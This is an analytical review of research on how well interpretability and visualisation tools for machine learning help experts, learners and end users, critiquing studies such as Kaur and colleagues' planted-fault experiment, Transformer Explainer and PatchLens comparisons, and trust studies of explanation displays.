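Subramonyam and Hullman started with 259 papers from an earlier survey and found another 155 through a keyword search. To qualify, a paper had to present an interactive visualisation, explain how users could change a model or its data through it, state its design goals and include some kind of evaluation. They sampled 52 of the 76 qualifying papers so that they could read each one closely. They don't claim that the sample represents the whole field.

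The reviewers read five papers together to agree on categories, then divided up the set and spent two to three hours on each paper. For every insight in a paper, they noted what the user had to know, which data and model the example used, and what anyone did or might do as a result. They separated observed actions, such as retraining a model with a new setting, from hypothetical ones, such as an expert's plan to use the tool. Most papers were coded by only one reviewer, so borderline cases rest on one person's judgement.

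In 76.9 per cent of the papers, the designers consulted experts about what the tool should do. Half of the papers involved machine learning experts, but only five involved both machine learning and domain experts, although many of the tools require both kinds of knowledge. These early consultations included 2 to 20 people, and in three papers the experts were the authors themselves. Very few papers described how the designers recruited their experts or what the experts knew. One paper described an imaginary user who was unfamiliar with complex models but had to interpret parameter weights and residuals (the gaps between predictions and true values).

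There was even less evidence that the tools helped. In 27 of the 52 papers, someone acted on what the tool showed. This was an expert in 15 papers and the authors, in their own examples, in the other 12. Only 19 papers described or quantified the effect of an action on the model or on the process of building it. All 52 included a case study and about two-thirds reported users' opinions, but only eight measured how well people performed.

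The sample also includes GAN Lab and CNN Explainer, which are teaching tools and involve no faulty model to repair. Leaving them out would hardly change the result, since at most 19 of the remaining 50 papers report an effect.

Many designers demonstrated their tools on standard data sets. Nine papers used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, seven used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and six used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Standard data sets make tools easier to compare, but researchers already know them well. A new display that shows a model confusing two similar digits has passed a basic check, but it may not reveal a fault that nobody has seen before. The CNNVis team found MNIST too simple to offer much insight into diagnosing and improving a model.

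### Why a tool may work only for its designers

Subramonyam and Hullman argue that a tool can overfit, much as a machine learning model does when it performs well on its training examples but badly on new ones. Designers who work closely with a few experts learn which faults those experts encounter, which charts they can read and how large their models are. If the same experts then evaluate the tool, they test it under the conditions it was built for.

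The expert advisers for CNNVis, for example, worked with its designers for a year, which gave them plenty of time to learn what its clusters of image patches meant. A new user would not have had that time. The tool was also meant for networks that sort images into fewer than 100 classes, whereas the usual version of ImageNet has 1,000. If an engineer's larger network had the same kind of fault as the CNNVis expert's, the engineer might still be unable to find it with the tool.

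A successful case shows that a tool can help at least once. To show that it usually helps, researchers would need to study many more cases, report the failures, and compare the tool with what experts do without it, such as writing their own debugging code. The LSTMVis team acknowledged exploring many possible analyses before choosing which to publish, but most papers don't report this, so readers can't tell how many attempts it took to find the published examples.

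### The defence of small studies

Subramonyam and Hullman accept that much of this work resembles a design study, in which researchers build a tool for a few people with a real problem and then reflect on what they learned. Such studies explore what might work, and it may be too early to expect their results to hold everywhere. The method also suits the subject. ActiVis's designers worked with engineers and discovered why its first two versions had failed. A large questionnaire might have missed those reasons.

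Experts are also scarce. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* that domain experts are hard to assemble, especially ones not already working on the tool. Finding fifty engineers whose networks are similar and have similar faults would be even harder.

This defends the method well, but not the broader conclusions some designers draw from it. Several of the reviewed papers cited earlier tools as proof that visualisation had achieved "great success" with neural networks, although the evidence for those tools was of the same limited kind. Subramonyam and Hullman ask designers to report how long experts took to learn a tool, what confused them, how large a model it can handle and how the model performed before and after any change. These recommendations are tentative because Subramonyam and Hullman have not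 tested them. Most would take little extra work, even in a study with three participants.

### Data scientists and planted faults

In most case studies, nobody knows in advance what the expert should find. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues set a task with known answers. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work, then built those problems into a task for 11 participants. Each participant received 1994 census data, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, a tool for explaining the model and a printed tutorial.

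Six participants used a generalised additive model (GAM), a type of model that is simple enough to display in full. It has a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(hours worked) + …

The other five used SHAP charts of a more complicated model built from decision trees. Both tools showed a ranking of the most important features, a plot for each feature and a breakdown of individual predictions.

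One of the planted faults imitated the common shortcut of replacing missing ages with the average, which was 38 in these data. Kaur and colleagues gave this age to 10 per cent of the high earners and to nobody else, so the model learned to associate being 38 with a high income. The charts showed a jump in its predictions at that age.

| Problem in the task | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
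| Age set to 38 for a tenth of high earners | 4 |
| Federal employees split among three labels with the same meaning | 1 |
| Education recorded in two separate features | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| A model trained on 1994 data proposed for use today | 10 |
| Only 20 wrong predictions available as a guide to improving the model | 8 |

The first four problems were faults in the data, while the last two came up through direct questions. Participants noticed the data faults 11 times in total, an average of one out of four each, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

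Some participants saw the evidence but explained it away. One said of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". By contrast, two participants made little use of the tool because its explanations were not what they expected. Many also overlooked that the charts had different scales, so they misjudged how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

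### Misread axes and scrambled charts

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, who saw static charts of the same data and models. About half saw the real charts. The others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important.

People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly more likely to voice suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. They also rated the model about as ready for deployment as the other group did. Across both groups, about two-thirds rated its readiness highly. Most based this rating on intuition and past experience, including experience with similar performance figures.

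The survey also asked participants what the axes meant. At most 5.6 per cent accurately explained the score axis on any of the three chart types, and roughly half did not understand it at all. Many mistook the score for the model's prediction or the person's actual income group.

The score is measured in log-odds, where adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the model gives someone a 25 per cent chance of a high income, which is odds of 1 to 3, a feature with a score of 1 raises the chance to about 48 per cent. If the chance is already 90 per cent, the same score raises it only to about 96 per cent. A reader who mistakes the score for a probability will not expect bars of the same length to represent a change of more than 20 percentage points for one person and about six for another.

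GAM users answered more questions about the charts correctly and reported less mental effort than SHAP users. This may be partly because a GAM has one curve per feature, whereas a SHAP plot is a cloud of dots, since SHAP can give two people of the same age different scores for their age.

Participants who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. Experience had a correlation of only −0.17 with confidence in the explanations and −0.27 with confidence in the model, although Kaur and colleagues describe the link as strong. Experience therefore accounts for about 3 and 7 per cent of the variation in these two measures respectively, which is too little for designers to rely on it to prevent misreading.

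### Guidance for experts

Makers of expert tools tend to assume that users know the vocabulary. Kaur and colleagues' participants knew machine learning, but most did not know what these charts measured, and a tutorial did not solve the problem. The PatchLens workshops exposed a similar weakness in explanations separate from the display. An axis labelled "change in log-odds of a high income" would take little more space than "SHAP value" and would at least tell an expert what to look up. Kaur and colleagues suggest tools that answer follow-up questions and encourage slower reasoning, but did not build or test one.

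The study is limited as evidence about deep learning tools because it used a table of census data and models that were not neural networks. Every participant had a tool, so the results don't show whether people would have found more or fewer faults without one. The survey admitted anyone who rated their machine learning experience at 3 or more out of 7, including one person with two months' experience. Researchers who work with attribution graphs every day may need much less help, but they too had to learn what the nodes and lines meant.

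Experts need to know which conclusions a chart supports, as well as what its axes measure. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a doctor who sees the SHAP value for a patient's age in a prediction of heart disease. The doctor might assume that similar patients of a similar age have similar values, which is not always true. A plot of many patients makes this easier to check, but a reader may still mistake a pattern in the model for a cause of the disease.

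### Wider adoption, little testing

Experts now use explanation methods more than they did when Kaur and colleagues ran their study. According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), research since 2023 shows practitioners adopting toolkits for auditing and explaining models in their daily work. Many adapt SHAP and LIME to highlight what matters to the people they serve, but they still lack support for using the toolkits appropriately.

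*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that all the industry experts interviewed used SHAP or LIME. It predicts that they will rely less on these methods as they move to large language models, where both need a lot of computing power and memory. Their experience with SHAP and LIME charts may not help them much with whatever replaces these methods.

Popularity still influences the choice of method, as it did for the participant who trusted a public tool. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. (Jennifer Wortman Vaughan co-wrote both this paper and the study by Kaur and colleagues.) As reasons for choosing the method, 52.9 per cent cited ease of use or good documentation, 47.1 per cent cited popularity, and only 29.4 per cent cited rigorous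 research. Nearly a quarter either did not check whether the explanation matched the model's behaviour or assumed that it did.

More than three-quarters of these respondents nevertheless said the methods had helped them at least moderately. This seems to conflict with Moshkovitz and colleagues' own claim that explanations rarely influence real work, though people who found the methods useless may have been less likely to answer. The reported benefit is also hard to judge, because 44.1 per cent said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The same share had difficulty explaining results to end users.

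User studies remain uncommon, although estimates vary widely. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its classification, 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method and 11 per cent included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them.

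Suh and colleagues arrived at a much lower figure, 0.7 per cent. They searched the titles and abstracts of 18,254 papers on explainable AI for terms that suggested human testing, such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". This left 253 papers, of which 128 had tested an explanation with people. The search terms did not include "user study", one of the most common names for such a test, so the true share is probably higher. Suh and colleagues calculate that even a tenfold undercount would bring it only to 7 per cent.

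Of those 128 studies, thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some had only two or three domain experts. Many recruited students, even for systems intended for doctors or pilots. Subramonyam and Hullman had found much the same weaknesses in visualisation research.

### From seeing a fault to fixing it

There has been more progress in letting users act on what they see. Xing and colleagues found that 60.3 per cent of the visualisation papers they reviewed reported users acting inside the tool, such as by changing a setting, correcting a label or rewording a prompt. The share rose over the decade to roughly 65 per cent in 2022–25. In another 12.5 per cent, users acted outside the tool, often by writing code. The remaining 27 per cent reported no action or described only a hypothetical one.

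The survey by Xing and colleagues recorded whether users acted, not whether the model improved as a result, so their description of it as "unequivocal evidence" of the merits of visual tools in machine learning is too strong. Subramonyam and Hullman looked for reports of effects on the model and found them in only 19 papers. Xing and colleagues did not repeat that count for newer work, and they list the effect of explanation-only tools on models as an open research question.

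The tools also focus on a late stage of model development. Of 118 systems for steering that development, 95 displayed evaluation results, but only 33 displayed information from data preparation. An engineer who sees only evaluation results might notice that predictions jump at age 38 without learning that someone had filled in the missing ages. All four faults that Kaur and colleagues planted were in the data. Only about 15 papers in the whole collection described a way to save and compare earlier versions of a model, which an engineer would need to check whether a repair had worked.

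### Interpretability researchers as users

There is less evidence on researchers who study the insides of language models, although many of the newest tools are for them. Some of it comes from people promoting their own tools. In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) say that researchers who use several software libraries may have to convert one library's output before another can read it, a problem their framework is meant to solve. *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, an online guide to making interpretability more useful in practice, says that most practitioners do not adopt these methods because they require specialised libraries and deep knowledge of a model's internals, and simpler alternatives often exist.

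Davis (2025), in *Visualizing Interpretability*, surveyed researchers, but the chart of results shows only two responses. Davis also interviewed one doctoral researcher, who valued interactive displays for forming and checking hypotheses but worried that colleagues were reluctant to try new tools. This evidence is enough to suggest questions for a larger study, but too limited to describe how the field works.

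A larger study may be coming. Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025) invites researchers to 15- to 30-minute interviews about their experiences and difficulties with interpretability techniques. Lincroft, who led the work on PatchLens, is one of the investigators. No results appear to be public yet. Interviews can show which tools researchers use and what frustrates them, but measuring how often they misread an attribution graph would require a test like Kaur and colleagues', with faults planted in a language model.

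## Experiments on what learners gain

Learners are easier to test than engineers because researchers can ask them questions with known answers. Four teams have compared what people know after using an interactive tool with what they know after reading, watching a video, using another tool or having no lesson. Three of the teams had built one of the tools they tested, so the details of each comparison matter.

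### TransforLearn against blog tutorials

*TransforLearn*, by Gao, Shao and colleagues, presents a tool of the same name that shows a transformer translating English sentences into Chinese. The researchers tested it on 16 computer science students who were new to transformers. Eight used the tool and eight read well-known blog tutorials. The researchers then gave all of them eight open questions from job interviews at technology companies and scored the answers from 1 to 5. One question was why a transformer scales down its attention scores before applying softmax.

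The tool group had higher average scores on most of the eight questions, with a clear advantage on at least five. It was also significantly faster on five questions.

However, the test suited the tool better than the blogs. Participants could consult their material while answering, and the blogs barely explained some of the topics tested. One question asked for the components of the feed-forward network. Tool users could read them off the screen, while blog readers couldn't find an explanation and guessed. Another asked participants to pick out important words from an attention matrix, which the tool displays.

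Blog readers averaged 3.75, against 3.25 for the tool group, on a question about two supporting operations, residual connections and layer normalisation, which the blog answered directly. Gao and colleagues attributed this to reliance on the blog's text instead of independent thought, but many of the tool group's best answers also came straight from the material in front of them. The experiment shows that people can look up an answer faster in material that contains it, but it is weaker evidence of what either group had learned.

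### Transformer Explainer against a blog post and a video

Cho and colleagues ran two studies of Transformer Explainer, which shows GPT-2 predicting the next token. The 145 people in the earlier study tried both the tool and a blog post. They mostly preferred the tool, enjoyed it more, and said they were more likely to recommend it or use it again. These answers helped the designers improve the tool.

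The later study tested knowledge. Its 90 participants, recruited online, were interested in how text-generating AI works but rated their familiarity with generative AI as low. About 30 per cent had a background in computer science or information technology. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the tool, a popular blog post about GPT-2 or a video by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. They cut irrelevant material from the blog post and video so all three covered the same topics.

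Participants studied for up to 45 minutes, then took a multiple-choice quiz without the material. The seven questions asked:

- how a transformer generates text;
- which diagram matches its structure;
- what tokens and embeddings are (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token);
- what queries, keys and values do in attention;
- why attention has several heads;
- why a feed-forward layer follows attention;
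- how temperature and top-k affect the output.

The tool group answered 73.3 per cent of the questions correctly on average, or about five out of seven. Both other groups scored significantly lower (p = 0.021 for each comparison). The paper plots their averages in a chart but describes them in the text only as similarly low.

The tool's advantage was clearest on topics with interactive features. Its users did better than video viewers on the overall structure and better than blog readers on temperature and top-k. They did comparatively badly on the feed-forward layer, the only topic without an interactive feature of its own. This pattern is consistent with interaction helping people learn, but each result depends on a single question and about 30 people per group. The feed-forward question may also have been harder.

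### How much weight the 90-person study can bear

Cho and colleagues tested only whether the tool did better than the alternatives, not whether it did worse. When a result goes in the expected direction, this one-sided test gives half the p-value of a two-sided one. The quiz result's p-value of 0.021 would therefore be 0.042 in a two-sided test, still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Tool users rated their overall experience higher than video viewers did (p = 0.033), found the material less demanding than blog readers did (p = 0.044), and felt more able than video viewers to explain the basics of a transformer (p = 0.047). All three p-values exceed 0.05 when doubled.

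The exclusions are a bigger concern, because the researchers removed 38 of the 128 people who began the study, or 30 per cent. Participants had to answer at least two of three easy questions about the study material, such as the range of the tool's temperature slider. The researchers also removed people who rushed the quiz or spent no more than five minutes on the material. Some filter was necessary because online participants sometimes click through a study for the payment.

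But the filter was applied after random assignment, and the easy questions differed between groups. If weaker blog readers got bored and gave up while weaker tool users stayed, excluding those readers would raise the blog group's average and hide some of the tool's advantage. If more of the weaker tool users were excluded instead, the filter would exaggerate the advantage. The paper does not break down the exclusions by group, so readers can't tell which happened.

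The researchers also had a stake in the result. They had spent more than a year refining their tool, and they chose and edited the alternatives they compared it with. Two of the three instructors who helped to set the learning objectives and review the quiz were co-authors. However, the researchers chose strong alternatives. The blog post belongs to a series that ranks at the top of Google's search results, and the video has more than 7.5 million views.

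In a news article, Georgia Tech (2026) credits Transformer Explainer with improving AI literacy and countering misconceptions, and Cho adds that understanding next-token prediction helps people use AI more carefully. The experiment did not test whether it does. It supports the narrower claim that motivated beginners who spend up to 45 minutes with the tool can answer more questions about transformers immediately afterwards than those who use the blog post or video used for comparison.

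### PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

Lincroft and colleagues later compared Transformer Explainer with their own tool, PatchLens, which lets people read and replace a language model's activations. Their 61 participants had no formal background in AI, though 52 used generative AI at least several times a week. For the study, 32 used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer.

The quiz had 13 multiple-choice questions, mostly about how chatbots behave. In one, a model writes that it is 99 per cent sure the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin, and participants have to say where the "99 per cent" came from. The correct answer is that the model generated it in the same way as the rest of the sentence. Other questions were about what text a chatbot receives as input, and whether its explanation of an earlier answer is a record of how it reached that answer. Cho and colleagues had asked mainly about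 a transformer's parts, so scores on the two quizzes are not comparable.

PatchLens users answered 7.44 questions correctly on average, 1.22 fewer than Transformer Explainer users, who averaged 8.66. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2.78 fewer to 0.34 more correct answers for PatchLens users.

That range includes zero, so the study does not establish that Transformer Explainer teaches more. It also does not show that the tools are equally good, because the range includes a Transformer Explainer lead of 2.78 questions, more than a fifth of the quiz. To show that two tools are equal for practical purposes, researchers have to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter. If they chose one question, the whole range would have to lie between −1 and 1, but it extends far below −1.

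The study was too small to be conclusive. With 61 people, it could reliably detect only a difference of 2.20 questions or more, nearly twice what was observed. Still, the interval excludes a PatchLens lead of more than about a third of a question.

Lincroft and colleagues repeated the analysis in several ways, and Transformer Explainer came out ahead each time:

| Analysis | Difference in questions correct (PatchLens minus Transformer Explainer) |
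|---|---|
| Main analysis | −1.22 |
| Leaving out a question that uses the term "weights" | −0.91 (of 12) |
| Leaving out the easiest question | −1.13 (of 12) |
| Adjusting for two differences between the groups at the start | −1.28 |
| Restoring six excluded participants | −0.54 |

The question about weights concerned what happens when a user includes examples in a prompt. All four answer options mentioned the model's weights or its stored training data, but the PatchLens lessons never use the word "weights". A PatchLens user could therefore have understood the idea without recognising the right answer.

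In the last row, putting six excluded people back into the analysis cut the difference by more than half. This is also a reason for caution about the 90-person study, which excluded a much larger share of its participants.

The PatchLens team had an incentive to find that its tool taught more, but its result somewhat favoured Transformer Explainer. Transformer Explainer's good performance in the earlier study is therefore unlikely to have come entirely from its designers' choices. The comparison doesn't show how much people learn from either tool, because it had no group that used neither.

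### Prompts, effort and complaints

The groups differed most in what they did with the tools. Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. The PatchLens group ran 211 different prompts of its own, including variations on the tool's examples. The Transformer Explainer group ran 27, and nine of its users ran none.

Many PatchLens users kept the form of a tutorial question but changed its content. One participant adapted the tutorial's prompt about an unstated favourite colour to ask about a favourite pet and then "my mother's name". Others made up number patterns or asked for the capitals of countries. These small experiments suggest that an example can teach beginners what kind of question to ask.

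However, the two tools did not encourage this equally. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial includes 18 prompts and a suggestion that learners try their own. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already running. The figures therefore partly reflect what participants thought they were supposed to do.

They also seem to conflict with Cho and colleagues' study, in which 26 of the 30 tool users named interactivity as one of the most helpful features and many mentioned entering their own text. This may be because people count small changes as their own text. Nearly half of the Transformer Explainer users in the PatchLens study extended an example sentence, which one of Cho and colleagues' participants might have called adding "my own words".

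PatchLens users reported less mental effort, with a median of 7 out of 10 compared with 8 (p = 0.009). This is surprising for a tool in which people alter a model's activations, and Lincroft and colleagues present it as a strength. Lower effort is an advantage if people learn as much, but they may have found the material easier because it covered fewer difficult ideas. The quiz was too imprecise to distinguish these explanations.

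Both tools fell below the usability benchmark of 68, with PatchLens at 59.1. Their users complained about different things:

| Complaint | PatchLens users | Transformer Explainer users |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty finding or using a control | 34% | 10% |
| Difficulty understanding what the display shows | 38% | 24% |
| Jargon or missing background knowledge | 9% | 45% |
| General confusion | 6% | 34% |
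| Too much information or complexity | 19% | 31% |

Lincroft and colleagues conclude that PatchLens users struggled with the interface, while Transformer Explainer users struggled with the material. The figures on jargon support this. But the most common complaint about PatchLens was difficulty understanding what its rows, layers, cells and values mean. A layer is part of the model as well as a column on the screen, so someone who cannot interpret it also has a problem with the material, even if they describe it as a problem with the grid.

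The percentages come from short written answers, which two researchers sorted into categories. They often disagreed at first and settled each case by discussion. The large difference over jargon probably comes from the tools themselves, since one teaches terms such as "embedding" and the other avoids them. The smaller differences could easily change with another sample or another pair of researchers.

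### The same lesson with and without interaction

Transformer Explainer differs from a blog post in its wording, pictures and order of topics as well as its interactive features. A better test of interaction would vary only the interactive features. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this in a study with 605 people and four interactive articles from Google, which covered language models, fairness, diversity and the assumptions built into data sets.

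Each participant was assigned one topic. Some used the interactive article, some read a static PDF with the same explanations, and some had no tutorial. Before and after, they answered multiple-choice questions based on real incidents. In one, a company uses AI to sort job applications, and the participant has to identify the problem and choose ways to reduce it.

On the data set topic, the average score rose from 0.53 to 0.67 (out of 1) among people who used the interactive article, a statistically significant gain. But it also rose from 0.46 to 0.58 in a third group, who had no tutorial. Most of the first group's gain may therefore have come from practice or from easier questions in the second test.

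When Zhao and colleagues compared the three conditions, adjusting for people's earlier scores, the differences were tiny. The PDF group scored 0.01 lower than the interactive group, and the group without a tutorial scored 0.04 lower than the interactive group. Neither difference was significant. They nevertheless write in their abstract that interactive simulations "effectively enhance AI literacy across topics". That claim relies on gains within the interactive group, which are not evidence that interaction caused the improvement.

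The experiment's best evidence for the interactive articles comes from questions on topics that participants had not studied. People without a tutorial scored 0.14 lower on these than people who had used an interactive article, a significant difference after adjusting for scores on the assigned topic. The PDF group scored 0.06 lower than the interactive group, which was not a significant difference. This suggests that a lesson helps people think about other AI problems, but not that the lesson has to be interactive.

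The article on language models lets readers remove a word from a sentence and see which words a model predicts for the gap. They can then change the rest of the sentence and see how the predictions change. Scores on this topic fell in all three conditions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to grasp because they are probabilistic, so learners may need worked examples. Lincroft and colleagues suggest that the display may be the cause, and that learners might do better if they could see the model's internal states.

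Neither suggestion explains why scores also fell among people who had no tutorial, since the article could not have confused people who never saw it. The simplest explanation is that the second set of questions was harder, in which case the fall reveals little about language models or how to teach them. Giving half the participants the two sets in reverse order would have checked this.

Zhao and colleagues' result does not contradict the finding that Transformer Explainer beat a blog post. Their test was short, and many of their questions were about social problems with AI, which people can partly answer from general knowledge. Transformer Explainer also has a guided tour and a consistent picture of the whole model, either of which might help people learn even without sliders or custom text. But Zhao and colleagues' result weakens the idea that adding interaction reliably makes a lesson more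 effective.

### Felt and tested understanding

In the 90-person study, video viewers rated their understanding about as highly as tool users did, although they scored significantly lower on the quiz. One viewer rated their understanding 4 out of 5 but said, "I didn't really remember the details" when the quiz began. Blog readers had quiz scores similar to the video viewers' but rated their understanding significantly lower than tool users did. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth narrative can make people feel they understand something they cannot recall.

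They also suggest that interactive tools may help people judge their own understanding, because a learner who changes a setting immediately sees whether the result matches their expectation. The PatchLens study gives this little support. Both of its tools are interactive, but the group with the lower quiz scores rated itself slightly higher:

| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 57% | 67% |
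| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |

The difference in self-ratings was small enough to be due to chance. But a designer who collected only these ratings would have seen no sign that PatchLens users might know less. These users rated themselves just after answering the quiz, so even trying the questions did not make their ratings match their scores.

Lincroft and colleagues also converted each rating to a percentage, with 1 as zero and 5 as 100. On this scale, PatchLens users rated themselves above their quiz scores on six of the nine learning objectives, while Transformer Explainer users did so on only one. The conversion is arbitrary, because someone who chooses 3 out of 5 is not predicting a score of 50 per cent. The difference between the groups is therefore more informative than either figure. The groups may differ because unfamiliar terms remind people how much they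 don't know, and PatchLens uses few of them.

The mismatch was even clearer in the study by Zhao and colleagues, where people who used the interactive article on language models rated their AI literacy higher afterwards (3.77 out of 5, up from 3.56) but scored lower on the test. Those who interacted with the article more tended to report larger gains (a correlation of 0.45). Using the article seems to have made people more confident without improving their answers, although a harder second test could account for the lower scores.

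Within each group of the PatchLens study, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. A teacher could use such self-ratings to get a rough idea of which students need help. They are much less reliable for choosing between tools, because a tool can change how people feel about their knowledge as well as what they know.

### What the experiments measured and left out

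| | Knowledge test | Test beforehand | Self-rated understanding or literacy | Recorded behaviour | Test days or weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Eight open questions, with material at hand | No | No comparison between groups | Time taken to answer | No |
| Cho and colleagues (90 people) | Seven multiple-choice questions | No | Yes | Time spent, to check attention | No |
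| Lincroft and colleagues | 13 multiple-choice questions | No | Yes | Prompts run | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two questions before, five after | Yes | Yes | Clicks and scrolling | No |

Only Zhao and colleagues tested people beforehand. Random assignment lets researchers compare groups without such a test, but not measure how much anyone learned. Guessing would score 25 per cent on the PatchLens quiz, and both groups did much better, but some of that knowledge may have come from months of using chatbots. A group that took the quiz without a lesson would have shown how much.

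Users' behaviour is easy to record, but it is a poor substitute for testing what they learned. PatchLens users wrote far more prompts but did not score higher on the quiz. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the number of actions people took had little or no relationship with their improvement on most measures.

The most serious omission is a test of delayed recall. Nobody took a quiz days or weeks later, so a tool's advantage could disappear, or grow as people forget the video. Among the several participants in the 90-person study who commented on retention, one tool user expected interaction to help them retain the material, and one video viewer found it "hard to retain". Inviting the same people back for a ten-minute quiz would test both impressions. Retention matters because, as Lincroft and colleagues point out, learners go back to a chat window that shows none of what they were taught.

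The four experiments also leave open whether knowing how a model works changes how people use it, because none of them observed people using a chatbot after their lesson. Lincroft and colleagues cite conflicting evidence from other kinds of lesson. A short lesson on how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not stop people from accepting its wrong recommendations, and made them ignore more of its correct ones. After a two-hour workshop, students were better at rewording their questions and judging the answers.

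## Experiments on understanding and trust among end users

An end user who misreads an explanation may accept a bad decision or reject good advice, so researchers who study displays for end users often measure trust as well as understanding. Recent results seem to conflict. People with a better understanding of a biased loan model trusted it less, while people who saw a diagram of a chatbot's predicted personality, or a written description of a chart, reported more trust.

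### Five tools and a biased loan model

For *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) recruited 818 people online, about three-quarters of whom described themselves as beginners in machine learning or had no knowledge of it. Each person saw seven examples of a model recommending whether to give someone a loan, based on age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. In a test set, the model recommended loans for 24 per cent of men but only 1.4 per cent of women. In one example, a man and a woman with otherwise identical details received different recommendations.

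In the main comparison, 438 people each saw one of six displays from five tools. LIME, ELI5 and two kinds of SHAP chart show how far each feature pushed the decision towards yes or no. Ceteris-paribus profiles plot how the output would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same. Anchors gives a rule that, when met, nearly always leads to the same decision.

Participants had to say whether the model would approve the loan, which feature mattered most and which features pushed towards each answer. They also rated their trust in the model and answered questions about its fairness. The average totals over the seven examples were:

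| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall chart | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force chart | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The two displays that people understood least had the highest trust. Across individuals, comprehension and trust had a correlation of −0.28, so comprehension accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in trust. Most of the link ran through perceived bias. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust:

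0.27 × (−2.35) ≈ −0.63

Someone who scored ten points higher on comprehension would report about six points less trust on average. After accounting for perceived bias, Kaufman and colleagues found no significant link between comprehension and trust. This suggests that understanding lowered trust because it helped people notice the bias.

The comprehension questions favoured displays that list each feature's contribution. Ceteris-paribus profiles show how a prediction would change if, for example, an applicant worked longer hours. SHAP charts cannot reliably show this, but the profiles are not designed to rank features. The displays might have ranked differently on what-if questions.

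### Changing the display or the model

Kaufman and colleagues then ran three experiments to test cause and effect, each comparing two groups of about 75 people. The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit values to ceteris-paribus profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
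| Replacing the unfair model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Using a more complex display of the unfair model instead of a simpler one | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the last experiment, trust rose even though the model stayed the same. The more complex display added what-if plots that appeared when people hovered over a feature, while the simpler one removed the axes. Because the displays differed in both ways, the experiment doesn't show which difference affected trust.

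The smaller effects are also less certain than the paper suggests. It reports p < 0.001 for the trust difference of 0.20, but with groups of this size, a difference that small would normally have a p-value of about 0.2. The tests may have treated each person's seven sets of answers as independent. The effects of explicit values on comprehension and of the fairer model on trust are large enough to hold despite this problem, but the evidence that a display alone can change trust is weaker.

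Participants also trusted the model much more when they expected it to give them a loan, or thought it would be right to refuse them one (d = 1.26), a far larger difference than any effect of the displays. A high trust rating may therefore be a poor measure of what someone has learned from an explanation.

Bias against women is widely known, so seeing "sex" in a list of features may have made participants suspicious. Some called even the fairer model discriminatory. People might not notice a less familiar bias as easily, even with a clear display.

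### A diagram of a chatbot's personality

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tested a display for people who write their own chatbot's instructions. These instructions may have unintended effects, such as when a chatbot told to be supportive agrees with everything. Their tool uses the activations of a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to predict such traits before the conversation starts.

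To measure empathy, the researchers had another language model write 40 situations, such as a friend losing a job, and five pairs of opposite instructions, one to respond with compassion and the other with detachment. Llama responded to every situation under every instruction, producing 400 responses. The researchers averaged its activations over the empathetic responses and subtracted the average over the unempathetic ones. The result is a *persona vector*, a list of numbers that represents the direction in which activations change as responses become more empathetic.

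The tool then takes the activation at the last token of the user's instructions and calculates how far it points in that direction:

score = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ length of b

The a's are the numbers in the activation and the b's are those in the persona vector. If each list had only two numbers, with a = (3, 4) and b = (2, 0), the score would be (3 × 2 + 4 × 0) ÷ 2 = 3. The 4 would not count because it lies in a direction unrelated to the trait. The tool rescales the scores so that users can compare traits.

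The user sees a circular diagram called a sunburst. Its inner ring has green, red and grey sections for desirable, harmful and neutral traits. In the outer ring, each trait has a wedge that extends further the higher its score. Hovering over a wedge shows a description, a percentage and the opposite trait.

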